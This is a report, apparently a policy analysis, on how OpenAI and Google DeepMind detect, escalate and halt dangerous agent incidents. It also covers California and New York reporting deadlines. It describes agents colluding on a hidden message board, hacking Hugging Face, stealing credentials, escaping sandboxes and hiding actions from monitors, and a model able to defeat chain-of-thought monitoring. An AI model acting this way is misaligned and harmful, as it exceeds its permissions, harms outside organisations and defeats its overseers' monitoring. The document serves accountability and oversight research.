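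A week later the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server. On 5 July staff investigated the outage, found the administrator accounts and took the server offline. They rebuilt it without the flaws they had found, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

Staff had already found the message board twice, in late May and on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. They treated the incident as a break-in and closed the holes the intruders had used. If they had known that separate agents had been cooperating for weeks, they might have asked whether it was safe to run the same kind of agents again two days later.

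Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since the agents responsible came from runs that began on or after 7 July. But someone would then have had to decide when to restart it and would have had a reason to find out what had happened, whereas letting it continue required no further decision.

The agents moved much faster than this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined the new board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once agents could run code on one of Hugging Face's servers, they gained administrator-level control across several of the company's computing clusters in less than 13 hours.

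### Stopping the agents

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a security breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved the challenge it had been working on.

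OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its breach. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after making the connection.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported stopping all work involving the family of models that included the main attacker and locking away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main attacker and models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another, little-used version from the same family. Nine days passed between the link to Hugging Face and the last known shutdown, although OpenAI had started containing the agents on the first day.

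OpenAI began stopping the tests less than six hours after the alert of 19 July, 22 days after the alert of 27 June, and about 54 days after the observation in late May. It measured its response mainly from 19 July, when the security team began the investigation that led to Hugging Face, but the earlier dates matter more for preventing the attack.

Executives received regular updates during the response, and OpenAI reports that it reviewed the investigation and the repairs through its "established safety governance processes". It describes the SAG and the SSC in the same passage but does not mention a meeting, a recommendation or a date for either. The review could have happened in the first days, when OpenAI was deciding what to shut down, or weeks later, when it was checking the repairs.

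### The training pauses of July and August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the tests that had caused it and stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters on any job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of job before letting it resume.

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning went further, covering the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apparently after it had ended, but gave no start or end date. If the pause came after 20 July and had ended by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August.

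OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. On 26 August the company wrote that it was still using smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before going ahead. Two days later it restarted the run. OpenAI did not say who approved the restart, and on 26 August it was still working on clearer rules about who may stop a run or approve restarting it.

OpenAI had paused a model over its behaviour at least once before. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which the company published on 20 July, describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring long sequences of actions before letting some staff use the model again.

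### The 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI introduced something close to a decision deadline, but only for its engineers. Its new monitoring system passes suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, and the 30-minute target for an alert starts when the system flags a concern.

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are "expected to pause" the activity.

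The longest wait under this rule can be written as:

T = s + 30 minutes + 30 minutes + p

Here *s* is the time before the monitoring system notices the activity, and *p* is the time needed to carry out the pause. If an agent begins probing the network at 09:00 and the system notices at 09:10, the teams should be paged by 09:40 and decide by 10:10. If the system does not notice until the next day, the two half-hours begin then. OpenAI's wording allows for delay, since the company only "aims" to meet the first limit and expects, but does not guarantee, a pause at the second.

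For Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring beyond training and evaluation to all use of the model with tools. The company estimates that if its current monitoring of models' reasoning had been running in July, it would have detected the agents' early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

If the 12:03 alert on 19 July had counted as a page under the later rule, the teams would have had to rule out a false alarm by 12:33 or pause the tests. The agents began reading the 956 secrets at about 14:43, roughly two hours after that deadline. However, the alert concerned unusual use of credentials, and tracing it to ExploitGym took further investigation. Responders cannot pause an activity they have not yet identified, so the rule might have saved less time than that gap suggests.

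The more important part of the rule is that an engineer who is still unsure after half an hour is supposed to stop the job. On 27 June the on-call staff let the run continue because nobody had shown that it had to stop. The new default also removes some of the pressure on junior staff, who no longer need to prove that a model is dangerous before interrupting senior colleagues' expensive work.

The SAG, the chief executive and the SSC have no comparable rule on how long they may take or what happens to a model in the meantime. OpenAI chose to restrict Astra on 7 August because it could not rule out a danger, the same principle it later published for its engineers, but it might not treat another model the same way.

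There are reasons to treat the two decisions differently. Pausing one job for an afternoon causes little disruption, and staff can easily restart it. Deciding that a model is Critical can delay a whole line of research for weeks, and a hurried mistake would have serious consequences whether the SAG wrongly called the model Critical or wrongly cleared it. That explains why the SAG needs longer than half an hour, but not why a model should stay in use while the SAG decides.

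### What happened in September

An incident on 20 September, a month after OpenAI published the rule, tested how well staff could follow it. A research model in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

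OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically "as expected", which led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the August rule gave staff 30 minutes, and they exceeded that limit by about two hours. Even if the alert was less serious, the episode shows how an automatic stop can make people less likely to stop a run themselves. A reviewer who expects software to end a dangerous run may take its continued operation as a sign that it is safe.

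Detection worked much better than it had in the summer. The system flagged the problem and a person saw the alert, whereas in May and June the evidence had never reached the people who needed it. The delay came between seeing the alert and stopping the job. As Raj explains, the 35-second limit in Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, starts only when someone orders a stop.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other tool use involving its most capable models, and had announced this by 25 September. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one such flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by many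 websites, that an attacker could have exploited to run code on other people's systems.

After fixing these flaws, OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that this was 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September, the day of the incident. OpenAI therefore seems to have decided to pause within hours of the incident.

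The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, and so had no chance to comment beforehand on the pause's length or the conditions for ending it. OpenAI reported that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that would take more effort to exploit.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. If an agent can prevent an alert, a time limit that starts with that alert gives no protection. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the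 fixes.

### Incidents discovered later

OpenAI has also searched records of its agents' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions.

On 18 June agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Only the month of discovery is public, so OpenAI learned of the access between 44 and 74 days after it happened and took between 10 and 40 days to report it.

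By contrast, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. An attack is easier to confirm when the victim is already investigating a breach, and the developer also has little choice but to disclose it.

### How reliable the intervals are

OpenAI has published exact times for parts of the July incident, but many other intervals rest on the dates of its announcements.

| Interval | Length | Basis |
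|---|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June to the start of the attack on Hugging Face | 14 days | OpenAI gives both dates |
| Alert of 19 July to the first stopped tests | 5 hours 34 minutes | OpenAI gives both times |
| Link to Hugging Face to public disclosure | 1 day | OpenAI gives both dates |
| "Cannot rule out" to Critical designation | 25 days | Inferred from publication dates |
| Critical designation to release | 2 days | Known for the announcements; the dates of the internal decisions are unknown |
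| Reinforcement learning pause in the summer | 2 weeks | OpenAI gives the length but no dates |
| September alert to manual shutdown | About 2.5 hours | OpenAI's account, in news reports |
| September pause | 11 days | OpenAI's own count |
| Medicare access to government notification | 84 days | Both dates reported; exact date of discovery unknown |

The exact figures come from OpenAI and describe its own conduct. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and three of their researchers spent six days at its offices. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits that it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

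METR's investigation covers how the agents behaved, not how quickly OpenAI reacted. METR gives its formal scope as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the records it read dated from 7 July onwards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower scope of 7 to 13 July. Both ranges exclude the observation in late May and everything from the alert of 19 July onwards. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so METR did not check when staff escalated the warnings, who decided to let the June run continue or how the company chose when to restart.

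A publication date shows only the latest day on which OpenAI could have reached a conclusion. On 20 August, the SAG might have determined that Astra was Critical, and the company might then have held the announcement until the launch was ready. In that case, the determination would have taken 12 days less than it appears. An executive might also have left a recommendation unread for a week during the same 25 days. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know when the SAG received the test results, made its recommendation and heard back from the chief executive, but OpenAI has published none of these dates.

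## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's framework does not name a person or committee for any step. Where it requires approval, the approval must come from "the appropriate governance function." Anthropic, by contrast, gives its decisions to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group. Google's framework requires no approval in many cases, including most use of a model by Google's own staff.

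The current text appears to be version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. Rijo found that it was still the newest version listed on 23 September. In October, Google assessed its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, against a type of threshold that this version introduced.

### Critical and tracked levels

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower than the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and cover harm that is "significant" but not "severe". Google does not quantify either term, whereas OpenAI measures harm by the number of deaths and dollar losses.

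| Level | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift TCL | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks with significant harm | None stated |
| CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
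| Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None stated |
| Machine-learning research acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Has already sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
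| Machine-learning research automation level 1 (CCL) | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND and concern theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights. Google added level 2+, which extends RAND's second level with protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

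Google can determine that a model has reached the acceleration level only after AI progress has sped up, a delay that OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement also has. In version 1.0, the corresponding level covered a model that "could" significantly accelerate research, for example by making algorithms improve three times as fast. Version 2.0 covered a model that could or already did accelerate progress, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Since version 3.0, the definition has included no number and has covered only models that have already accelerated progress.

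### From a warning to a response plan

The first evidence usually comes from an early warning evaluation, a test based on a specific threat. Google tries to give the model the tools and computing power that people outside the company might use with it. The full process runs as follows:

1. Google carries out a critical capability assessment, in which it uses early warning evaluations and other evidence to estimate how close a model is to each level.
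2. It checks whether the model has reached an alert threshold, which can depend on expert judgement as well as test scores.
3. If the model has reached one, Google assesses its distance from the CCL and the risk it poses, with internal and outside experts "as needed".
4. Google writes and applies a response plan, which will usually consist of stronger security and safeguards against misuse.
5. If the model has reached a CCL or TCL, Google assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk left after the safeguards. For a CCL it must also write a safety case.
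6. The governance function decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

Google can release a model that has passed an alert threshold but has not reached a CCL or TCL, because it deems the risk of such a model acceptable. Customers can therefore be using the model while Google is still working out its response plan.

Google must carry out a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Later versions need another assessment only if they are materially more capable and Google believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google usually checks for such gains after each round of post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training run. It may rely on general benchmarks and a lighter set of early warning tests for this check.

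The framework sets no fixed point for assessing a model that only employees use. Google says it applies its process "as appropriate" throughout development, so it may well test such models early. But a new model could be in use inside the company for months before the framework clearly requires a first assessment.

Google can also skip the assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The governance function must first find that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL. This rule is sensible for a small trial because Google plans for the worst result, but outsiders may get a model before anyone has measured how dangerous it is.

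### Moving the alert threshold

A response plan doesn't have to include new safeguards. If Google judges that the risks remain acceptable and that the model is still "distant" from the CCL, the plan may include updating the alert threshold, which would normally mean raising it, so that the safety buffer stays appropriate.

A model can reach an alert threshold and still be far from the CCL, even though Google sets these thresholds only slightly below CCLs, because test scores are imperfect substitutes for real dangers. Suppose Google sets an alert at 12 out of 20 hacking tasks and a model solves 13. Experts discover that several solutions were on the internet, so the model may have remembered them. They conclude that it is still far from being able to help with a severe attack, and Google raises the threshold to 15.

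If the next model solves 14 tasks, it will not set off an alert or receive the closer assessment. That avoids unnecessary work if the experts were right, but if they were wrong, Google has removed the warning that might have revealed the mistake. It would be safer to replace the compromised tasks and keep the old threshold until the new test was ready.

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 handled this case differently. When a model was "quite distant" from a CCL, the response plan could add further assessments to show when stronger safeguards were needed. Google could also adjust its alert thresholds, in effect lowering them, if fast progress made its safety buffer too small. Version 3.1 keeps that option and also allows Google to update the thresholds when a model turns out to be less dangerous than the alert suggested.

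Version 3.1 does not specify who approves a response plan. The governance function approves residual risk before certain deployments, but a model below every CCL and TCL does not reach that step. The staff who run the tests might therefore be able to change the threshold themselves, though Google may have an internal rule against it.

### Where Google needs approval

Only some uses of a model require prior approval from the governance function. The table applies to models that have reached a CCL or TCL.

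| Activity | Misuse levels (CBRN, cyber, manipulation) | Machine-learning research and misalignment levels |
|---|---|---|
| External release | Approval needed | Approval needed |
| High-risk internal use | No approval needed | Approval needed |
| Other internal use | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| Further development | No approval of deployment safeguards; security must be adequate | No approval of deployment safeguards; security must be adequate |

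High-risk internal use means giving employees a model for work that could make a severe threat possible. Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research.

Further development never has to wait for a review of deployment safeguards. If a model reaches the cyber CCL during training and the review takes 60 days, Google can keep training it and let engineers use it during that time, and only the external release has to wait. The condition on security still applies, but Google can meet it without reaching the recommended level if it judges its security adequate for other reasons, for example because it matches other developers' protection of similar models. If every company relied on this comparison, they could all remain below the recommended level.

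Google does not require a review of misuse safeguards for internal use because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model. These measures do little against a model that attacks computer systems without anyone asking it to. The stealth and situational awareness TCL is meant to cover that danger, but a model could be very good at hacking before Google judged that it had reached this TCL. Google could then run it as an agent inside the company without the governance function's approval. It is also unclear whether a capability test counts as high-risk internal use, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking such a test.

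For misuse risks, Google may consider competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google sets no conditions, such as board approval or public acknowledgement, for reaching that conclusion. It does not list competitors' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards at the research and misalignment levels, which makes sense because a rival's weak controls would not make an uncontrolled model inside Google any safer.

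After a release, Google may revise its assessment in response to incidents and other new information. It must submit material changes to a safety case to the governance function for review. It has not promised to restrict the model during that review.

### Time limits in version 3.1

The only fixed period in version 3.1 is for reviewing the framework itself.

| Action | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Carry out a critical capability assessment | Before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases |
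| Judge how close a model is to a CCL after an alert | None |
| Write and apply a response plan | None |
| Approve a deployment that needs approval | Before the deployment, no number of days |
| Reassess misalignment risk once a model has reached the stealth and situational awareness TCL | "Periodic", no interval |
| Review a material change in a safety case after release | None |
| Tell governments about a dangerous model | None |
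| Review the framework | At least once a year |

Google should complete its next yearly review by 17 April 2027. It must review the framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own compliance with it, has been materially undermined. Each review covers both the framework and Google's compliance, and the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then look at the result. Version 3.0 called for a yearly update, while the current version calls only for a review, so Google can now meet the commitment without changing the framework.

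The provision on informing governments has no deadline, and it is weak in other ways too. Google "aims" to share information if a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety, and if telling the authorities would help to make frontier AI safer. This excludes a model that has only reached an alert threshold, as well as a model at a CCL if Google believes its safeguards work. Officials would therefore not learn of a disagreement within the company about whether the safeguards work. Google may have separate legal duties to report.

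### What earlier versions contained

In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A model was supposed to trigger an early warning before it came within either interval of a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

The interval between tests had to match the alert, which should come at or before a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach a CCL. Suppose a model would reach the CCL at 600 units, so that the alert comes at 100. A test at 99 units finds nothing, but the next one, at six times that compute, takes place at 594 units and gives a warning just before the CCL. If Google let effective compute grow eightfold between tests, the next one would take place at 792 units, after the model had passed the CCL.

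This calculation assumes that compute predicts dangerous abilities, which is only roughly true. Still, it gave outsiders a rule they could have checked if Google had published the figures. In version 3.1, the alert is supposed to warn the company that a model may reach a CCL before the next assessment. Google no longer specifies when that assessment will happen, so nobody can calculate how large the safety buffer must be.

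| Provision | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | Aim: every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | Before first external release and after material gains | Before first external release, with exceptions, and after gains that could change the risk judgement |
| Approval of response plans | Not mentioned | By corporate bodies, with three councils as examples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
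| Putting work on hold | Google would do this or add further protocols | A response plan may include it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Deployments that need approval | None specified, though safeguards had to be ready | General public release | All external releases; large-scale internal use at research CCLs | All external releases; high-risk internal use at research and misalignment levels |
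| Revision of the framework | Periodic review | Periodic review | Update at least once a year | Review at least once a year |

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was the only version to name any councils. It required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the response plan whenever a model reached an alert threshold, and gave three examples: the Google DeepMind AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework.

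Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published seven months later, no longer mentions the councils or requires approval after an alert, though the councils may still exist and do the same work. Google also removed its statement that a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold until adequate safeguards were ready. Version 1.0 had been firmer about such pauses, though it always offered an alternative, such as more precise tests.

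The framework has become stricter in other respects. Version 2.0 required approval only for a general public release, not for a limited release to selected customers. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to all external releases and to "large scale" internal use. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". The new wording covers a small team that lets a model build security systems, but it might not cover thousands of employees who use the same model for office work.

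Version 2.0 had two CCLs for models that might escape control, but version 3.0 described them as illustrative and set no explicit rules for accepting the risk. In version 3.1, Google turned the lower of the two into the stealth and situational awareness TCL, with an almost identical definition. The new name makes the danger sound less serious. Google no longer needs a safety case for a model that reaches this level, but the model now needs approval for external release and high-risk internal use. Version 3.1 also dropped the higher level, which covered models whose reasoning Google could no longer monitor reliably.

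### Why Google might leave the details open

Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance. Google writes that it has clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews include escalation procedures, but it does not describe any of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, calls the section thin and criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The commentary still considers the update an improvement overall, mainly because of the TCLs and the higher security standard.

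There are practical reasons for this vagueness. Google uses its models in a search engine, a consumer app, a cloud service and programming tools, and each already has its own lawyers and reviewers. A trial with 20 security experts doesn't need the same committee as a release to hundreds of millions of people. Large companies also reorganise often, so a framework that named every committee could soon be out of date. Following it would then delay an urgent decision if staff had to wait for a council that no longer met.

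Google also argues that the science of assessing these risks is still developing and that its judgements will often be partly subjective. If its rules relied on a poor test, Google could waste months on a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described the company's approach as evidence-based when they introduced version 3.0, and an evidence-based process has to allow people to change their minds about a test.

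These reasons justify flexible tests and different procedures for different releases better than they justify withholding the names of the people who decide. Version 2.0 gave three councils as examples without limiting Google to them, and the company could update a list of names whenever it reorganised. It could also say whether the governance function is independent of the managers responsible for a product's sales. Under the current text, a product executive acting alone could count as the appropriate governance function for a release.

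Vague roles also make it harder to check whether the company followed its own procedure. If OpenAI released a model without consulting its Safety Advisory Group, a former employee could point to the skipped step. A Google employee would first have to show which body the company should have consulted. Employees presumably have fuller internal instructions, so the vagueness may do little harm to Google's own decisions, but the public cannot check whether those instructions exist or how often they change.

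### The Gemini 2.5 alerts

The alert thresholds had their first important public test in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the threshold for cyber uplift level 1 without reaching the CCL itself. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later reached the one for CBRN uplift. Google responded to the cyber alert by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

Version 2.0, in force at the time, defined cyber uplift level 1 as help that reduces the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold, Google had to assess how close it was to this level, write a response plan and have corporate bodies approve the plan. Google could release the model before completing these steps, because the framework required approval before general public release only for models at a CCL.

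Google's response is appropriate for an early warning and resembles Anthropic's early work on its ASL-3 protections. It would have been harder to defend if the model had been very close to the Critical Capability Level (CCL), since people could already use the model while the safeguards were incomplete.

Version 2.0 did not require Google to publish when a model reached an alert threshold, when a council received the response plan or when the council approved it. These dates would show how well the process worked.

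Researchers at Google DeepMind also wrote a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. Google had described this type of argument in version 2.0 as a way to show that a model was below the first CCL for deceptive behaviour. Once a model becomes too capable for such an argument, the company has to show instead that its monitors would catch such behaviour.

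### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google now publishes much more about its tests. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) treated misalignment as an exploratory subject. The 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers each type of threat, tests by independent outsiders, attempts to get past the model's safeguards, and the risk of losing control of the model. Google also assessed how far AI has automated research at Google DeepMind. It found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had begun to automate some parts of the work.

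*Gemini 4 Argon*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google's main conclusion that the company could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" three levels: the cyber uplift CCL, the CBRN uplift CCL (for biological information), and the stealth and situational awareness TCL. Google put new safeguards in place, including a platform for monitoring AI agents and responding to their actions.

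Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a CCL needs a safety case and approval before release. A model that is only approaching one may need a response plan, but Google deems it acceptable to release. If Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the cyber CCL, it might also have been unsure whether the model had already reached it. Version 3.1 has no rule for that uncertainty, whereas version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to assume that a model had reached the threshold if it was unsure.

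Google released Argon more cautiously than its framework required. On 30 September it gave the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, and it also gave the US government early access, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The experts belonged to Google's Fairwind Program, which supports people who defend computer systems. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they could use it without the usual guardrails. Google would need the governance function's approval for such a release if Argon had reached a CCL or TCL, or if the company had skipped the capability assessment. But limiting access to a small group of known users could make the residual risk acceptable.

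The government received access under a voluntary process for models that are not yet public. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's plan to collect feedback and improve the guardrails before making the model available to everyone "as soon as possible". On 13 October, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety. At about the same time, the company opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers (Hindustan Times, *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*). The restricted period therefore lasted about two weeks, though Google had set no minimum.

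By the time of the limited release, Google's engineers were using Argon every day to debug and to move large collections of code. In one demonstration, a team of Argon agents found ways to save memory across Google's data centres, and Google freed more than 300 tebibytes by putting the changes into use. If Argon had reached the stealth and situational awareness TCL, Google would have had to decide whether work like this was high-risk. A model trying to evade oversight could do a great deal with the access needed to change software across data centres, though such work is not one of Google's two examples of high-risk use.

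If Google decides that a model at this TCL poses an unacceptable risk inside the company, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a reason to, though doing so makes it worse at difficult tasks. Argon was also much more aware than earlier models that it was being tested, which could make early warning evaluations less reliable. thezvi accepts that the three developers' practical decisions have seemed reasonable so far, but objects that "no one is willing to commit to anything". The developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement, an approach he thinks works only in a company with a strong safety culture.

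Two weeks after Argon's general release, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and again gave selected cybersecurity experts access first. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Carbon scored 71% on a test of fixing software flaws, against 68% for Argon, and that it could work on engineering problems for days. Google said it used the same safety and security measures as for Argon.

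The framework's requirements for Carbon depend on whether it was a new model or a new version of Argon. Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. If Carbon was a new model, it needed a full capability assessment before its first external release, unless Google used the exception for low-risk releases. If it was a new version of Argon, Google could skip the assessment if it decided that the improvement did not undermine its earlier judgement. When strong models appear two weeks apart, a yearly review of the framework cannot catch a mistake in that decision before people are using the model.

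### The May 2026 test

In May 2026, a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a test. Public confirmation came in September, 93 to 152 days later, depending on the exact dates. Some of that time may have passed before anyone at Google noticed. Anthropic disclosed its own three incidents six days after identifying them.

Version 3.1 was in force by then, but little in it would have applied. Its gates cover external releases and high-risk internal use, and Google does not say whether a test counts as either. Google promises to learn from incidents mainly by monitoring models already on the market. It aims to inform governments only if a model has reached a CCL, and a break-in during a test does not by itself show that one has. The most urgent need was to tell the three companies that someone had entered their systems, but Google has published no time limit for notifying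 the victims of such an incident.

The response would probably have begun with security engineers, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's safety report on Argon has a section on monitoring and prevention. The company now scans its training environments for weaknesses, and a dedicated team responds when a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. These measures could help Google detect the next problem much faster. Version 3.1 of the framework does not require the team to pass an incident to the governance function, and it sets no deadline for that function to decide whether the model may keep running.

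## Time limits set by law

Laws in California, New York and the European Union set several time limits that the companies' own frameworks lack. Most are deadlines for telling a government about an incident or a new model, and they do not limit how long a company may take to decide what to do. The main exception is in the EU's code of practice, which lets a company develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the model's risks acceptable.

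### California's SB 53

California's governor approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets these limits:

| Duty | Time limit | What starts it | Who receives the information |
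|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days | The company discovers the incident | State Office of Emergency Services |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The company discovers the danger | Police or another suitable authority |
| Summarise any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The calendar | State Office of Emergency Services |
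| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | The release | The public |
| Publish a material change to the company's framework, with reasons | 30 days | The change | The public |
| Share staff warnings about catastrophic danger | Every quarter | The calendar | The company's officers and directors |
| Report progress on a staff warning | Every month | The warning | The employee who gave it |

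The 15-day limit applies only to critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds. Three involve actual harm: death or injury caused by someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights, death or injury caused by a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

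If a model breaks into another company's database without injuring anyone, the break-in might therefore not qualify as an incident, unless the model also deceived its developer. An alarming test result is not an incident either, so a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon does not start the 15-day period. The state might learn of the result from the next summary on internal use, and the public from the report published with the model's release.

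The rule on staff warnings comes closer to setting a time limit for escalation. Large developers must let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. None of the three voluntary frameworks sets a time limit for this. But OpenAI's staff first noticed agents using an unauthorised message board about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, so a quarterly report might not have reached the directors until after the attack was over. The rule sets no deadline for the directors to respond.

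Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. The law could therefore make a decision deadline enforceable if a company chose to write one. If a company promised to decide within 14 days and took 30, the attorney general could sue. A company that promised only to act "promptly" would be much harder to sue, which gives companies a reason to leave out specific deadlines. That reason may be weak, because the maximum penalty per violation is only 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

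### New York's RAISE Act

New York allows much less time to report an incident. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's and adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

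The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives a company 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The period begins when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. As in California, the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

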